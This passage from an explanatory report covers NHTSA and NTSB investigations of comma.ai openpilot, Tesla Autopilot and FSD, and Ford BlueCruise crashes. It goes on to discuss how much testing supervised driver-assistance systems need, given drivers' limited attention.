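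It is also unclear which software was running in the crashes. Anyone can modify openpilot and install the modified version, called a fork. IT之家 reports that the RAV4 in Louisiana had a fork called FrogPilot, and comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to be running third-party software. *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) reports that NHTSA wants to know whether drivers in other crashes also used forks. Comma.ai may have little to correct if the fault is in something a fork's developers added, but official versions could have the same fault if it is in a network or planning code that the fork inherited.

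comma.ai forbids forks from weakening driver monitoring or removing the limits on commands, and requires those that change the safety code to keep passing its tests. But it can't be sure that every device in use follows these rules. This complicates validation as well as the investigation, because the company's tests apply to the version it released.

comma.ai's published steering scenarios did not include a stopped, slow or merging vehicle that the car had to brake for, although the company tested approaches to a stopped car separately before version 0.10. This gap doesn't indicate what caused the crashes, since investigators do not yet know which software was controlling each car's speed.

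The five crashes also don't give a crash rate. NHTSA found them through company reports, a consumer complaint and contact with the police, and may not know of others. The count may also include crashes in which openpilot was not driving. comma.ai claims more than 400 million miles of use, so three deaths would be 0.75 per 100 million miles, below the US average of 1.10 in 2025. This is not evidence that openpilot is safe, because the count may be incomplete and people use openpilot mainly on fast roads, where deaths per mile are usually lower.

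NHTSA will next collect data on each crash and evaluate "system performance and safeguards", as quoted in Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026). That includes both r and q. The Missouri crash bears most directly on q. If the driver was asleep, investigators need to know whether driver monitoring was active, what it detected and how the car responded.

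comma.ai had not answered requests for comment when the investigation became public, and neither had Hotz, who stepped back from daily management in 2022. By early December NHTSA had announced no finding. The agency's list of its newest investigations, covering 23 October to 19 November, contains no upgrade of the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage.

### Tesla's supervised systems

NHTSA has investigated Tesla for longer. Its first investigation, of Autopilot, was mostly about how drivers used the system. By the time NHTSA closed it, the agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. It concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, and that drivers expected it to do more than it could.

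Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. But the company reported 20 more crashes after the update, and NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked (Fortune, 2024). Such an update is hard to validate in advance because its success depends on how people respond to the warnings over months of driving.

Two later cases concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which works on city streets as well as motorways but is still a driver-assistance system. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in poor visibility, such as glare or fog. It upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then NHTSA had counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. The investigation covers more than three million vehicles, according to E&E News' *NHTSA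 expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

A central question in this engineering analysis is whether FSD can detect when its cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver in time. Tesla has updated the software for this, and NHTSA (2026) planned to examine how well the update detects poor visibility, which cars can use it, and six more incidents that may be related. A policy that drives well in clear weather may still fail in poor visibility, because a driver can't compensate for a limitation that the system doesn't report.

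The other case is about the policy's own decisions. NHTSA opened it as a preliminary evaluation in 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had driven through red lights or on the wrong side of the road. It covered about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. NHTSA's list for late October to mid-November 2026 shows no upgrade of this case either, and no new investigation of Tesla.

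All these inquiries depend on companies reporting crashes promptly. In August 2025 NHTSA began a separate audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), because of the timing of numerous reports from Tesla. Late reports matter for validation because a company may have replaced the software before the regulator learns of the crash.

### Does supervision justify lighter proof?

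The case for requiring less testing of a supervised system is that its driver can correct its mistakes. A driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers. If a supervising driver corrects 99% of the mistakes that would otherwise be fatal, the system could make such mistakes 100 times as often with the same number of deaths, and its developers could show that it meets this lower standard in 2.75 million miles. Requiring 275 million miles would keep useful products off the market, and drivers can always switch the system off.

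That calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that drivers correct 99% of the system's mistakes. If they correct only 80%, the system can make mistakes only five times as often, and the distance rises to 55 million miles. The developers would also have to work out which of the drivers' interventions had prevented a death.

Research on attention gives good reason to doubt that drivers stay so reliable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. She also pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the hardest moments with less practice. In a small study by IIHS and MIT researchers, drivers of a partly automated Volvo were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

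In AAA's tests in heavy traffic, driver assistance needed help every 3.8 miles, and each intervention reminded the driver to watch the road. Such reminders would be rare with openpilot, which comma.ai advertises as able to drive for hours without intervention.

NTSB describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford hit a stationary car in the middle lane of a motorway and killed its driver. A week later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. NTSB found that neither the driver nor the system had braked or steered before the Philadelphia impact. Moments earlier, a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the same two cars, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

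Afterwards, the NTSB recommended that driver-monitoring systems time their first and later alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. It also repeated its call for new cars to detect drivers impaired by alcohol. These measures would reduce q, but an alert may still come too late for the driver to avoid a stopped car, and a driver watching the road may not react to the car.

The safety benefit of driver assistance has to be shown for each product. Defenders of supervision can plausibly argue that people driving without assistance can also be distracted, drunk or asleep, and that a system that keeps the car in its lane may prevent some of their crashes. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) attributes the claim that driver support may improve safety to "some stakeholders". IIHS has found no convincing evidence that partial automation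 prevents crashes, in contrast to automatic emergency braking.

A company that relies on drivers to supervise its system could measure how often they miss hazards. By the same rule that gives 275 million miles, it would need about 300 staged hazards without a miss to show with 95% confidence that drivers miss fewer than 1%. Each driver can be surprised only once, so the company would need about 300 drivers, who should have used the system for weeks beforehand so that they trust it as owners do. It would have to stage the hazards on a track or in a driving simulator, where drivers who know they are being tested probably pay more attention than they would in everyday driving.
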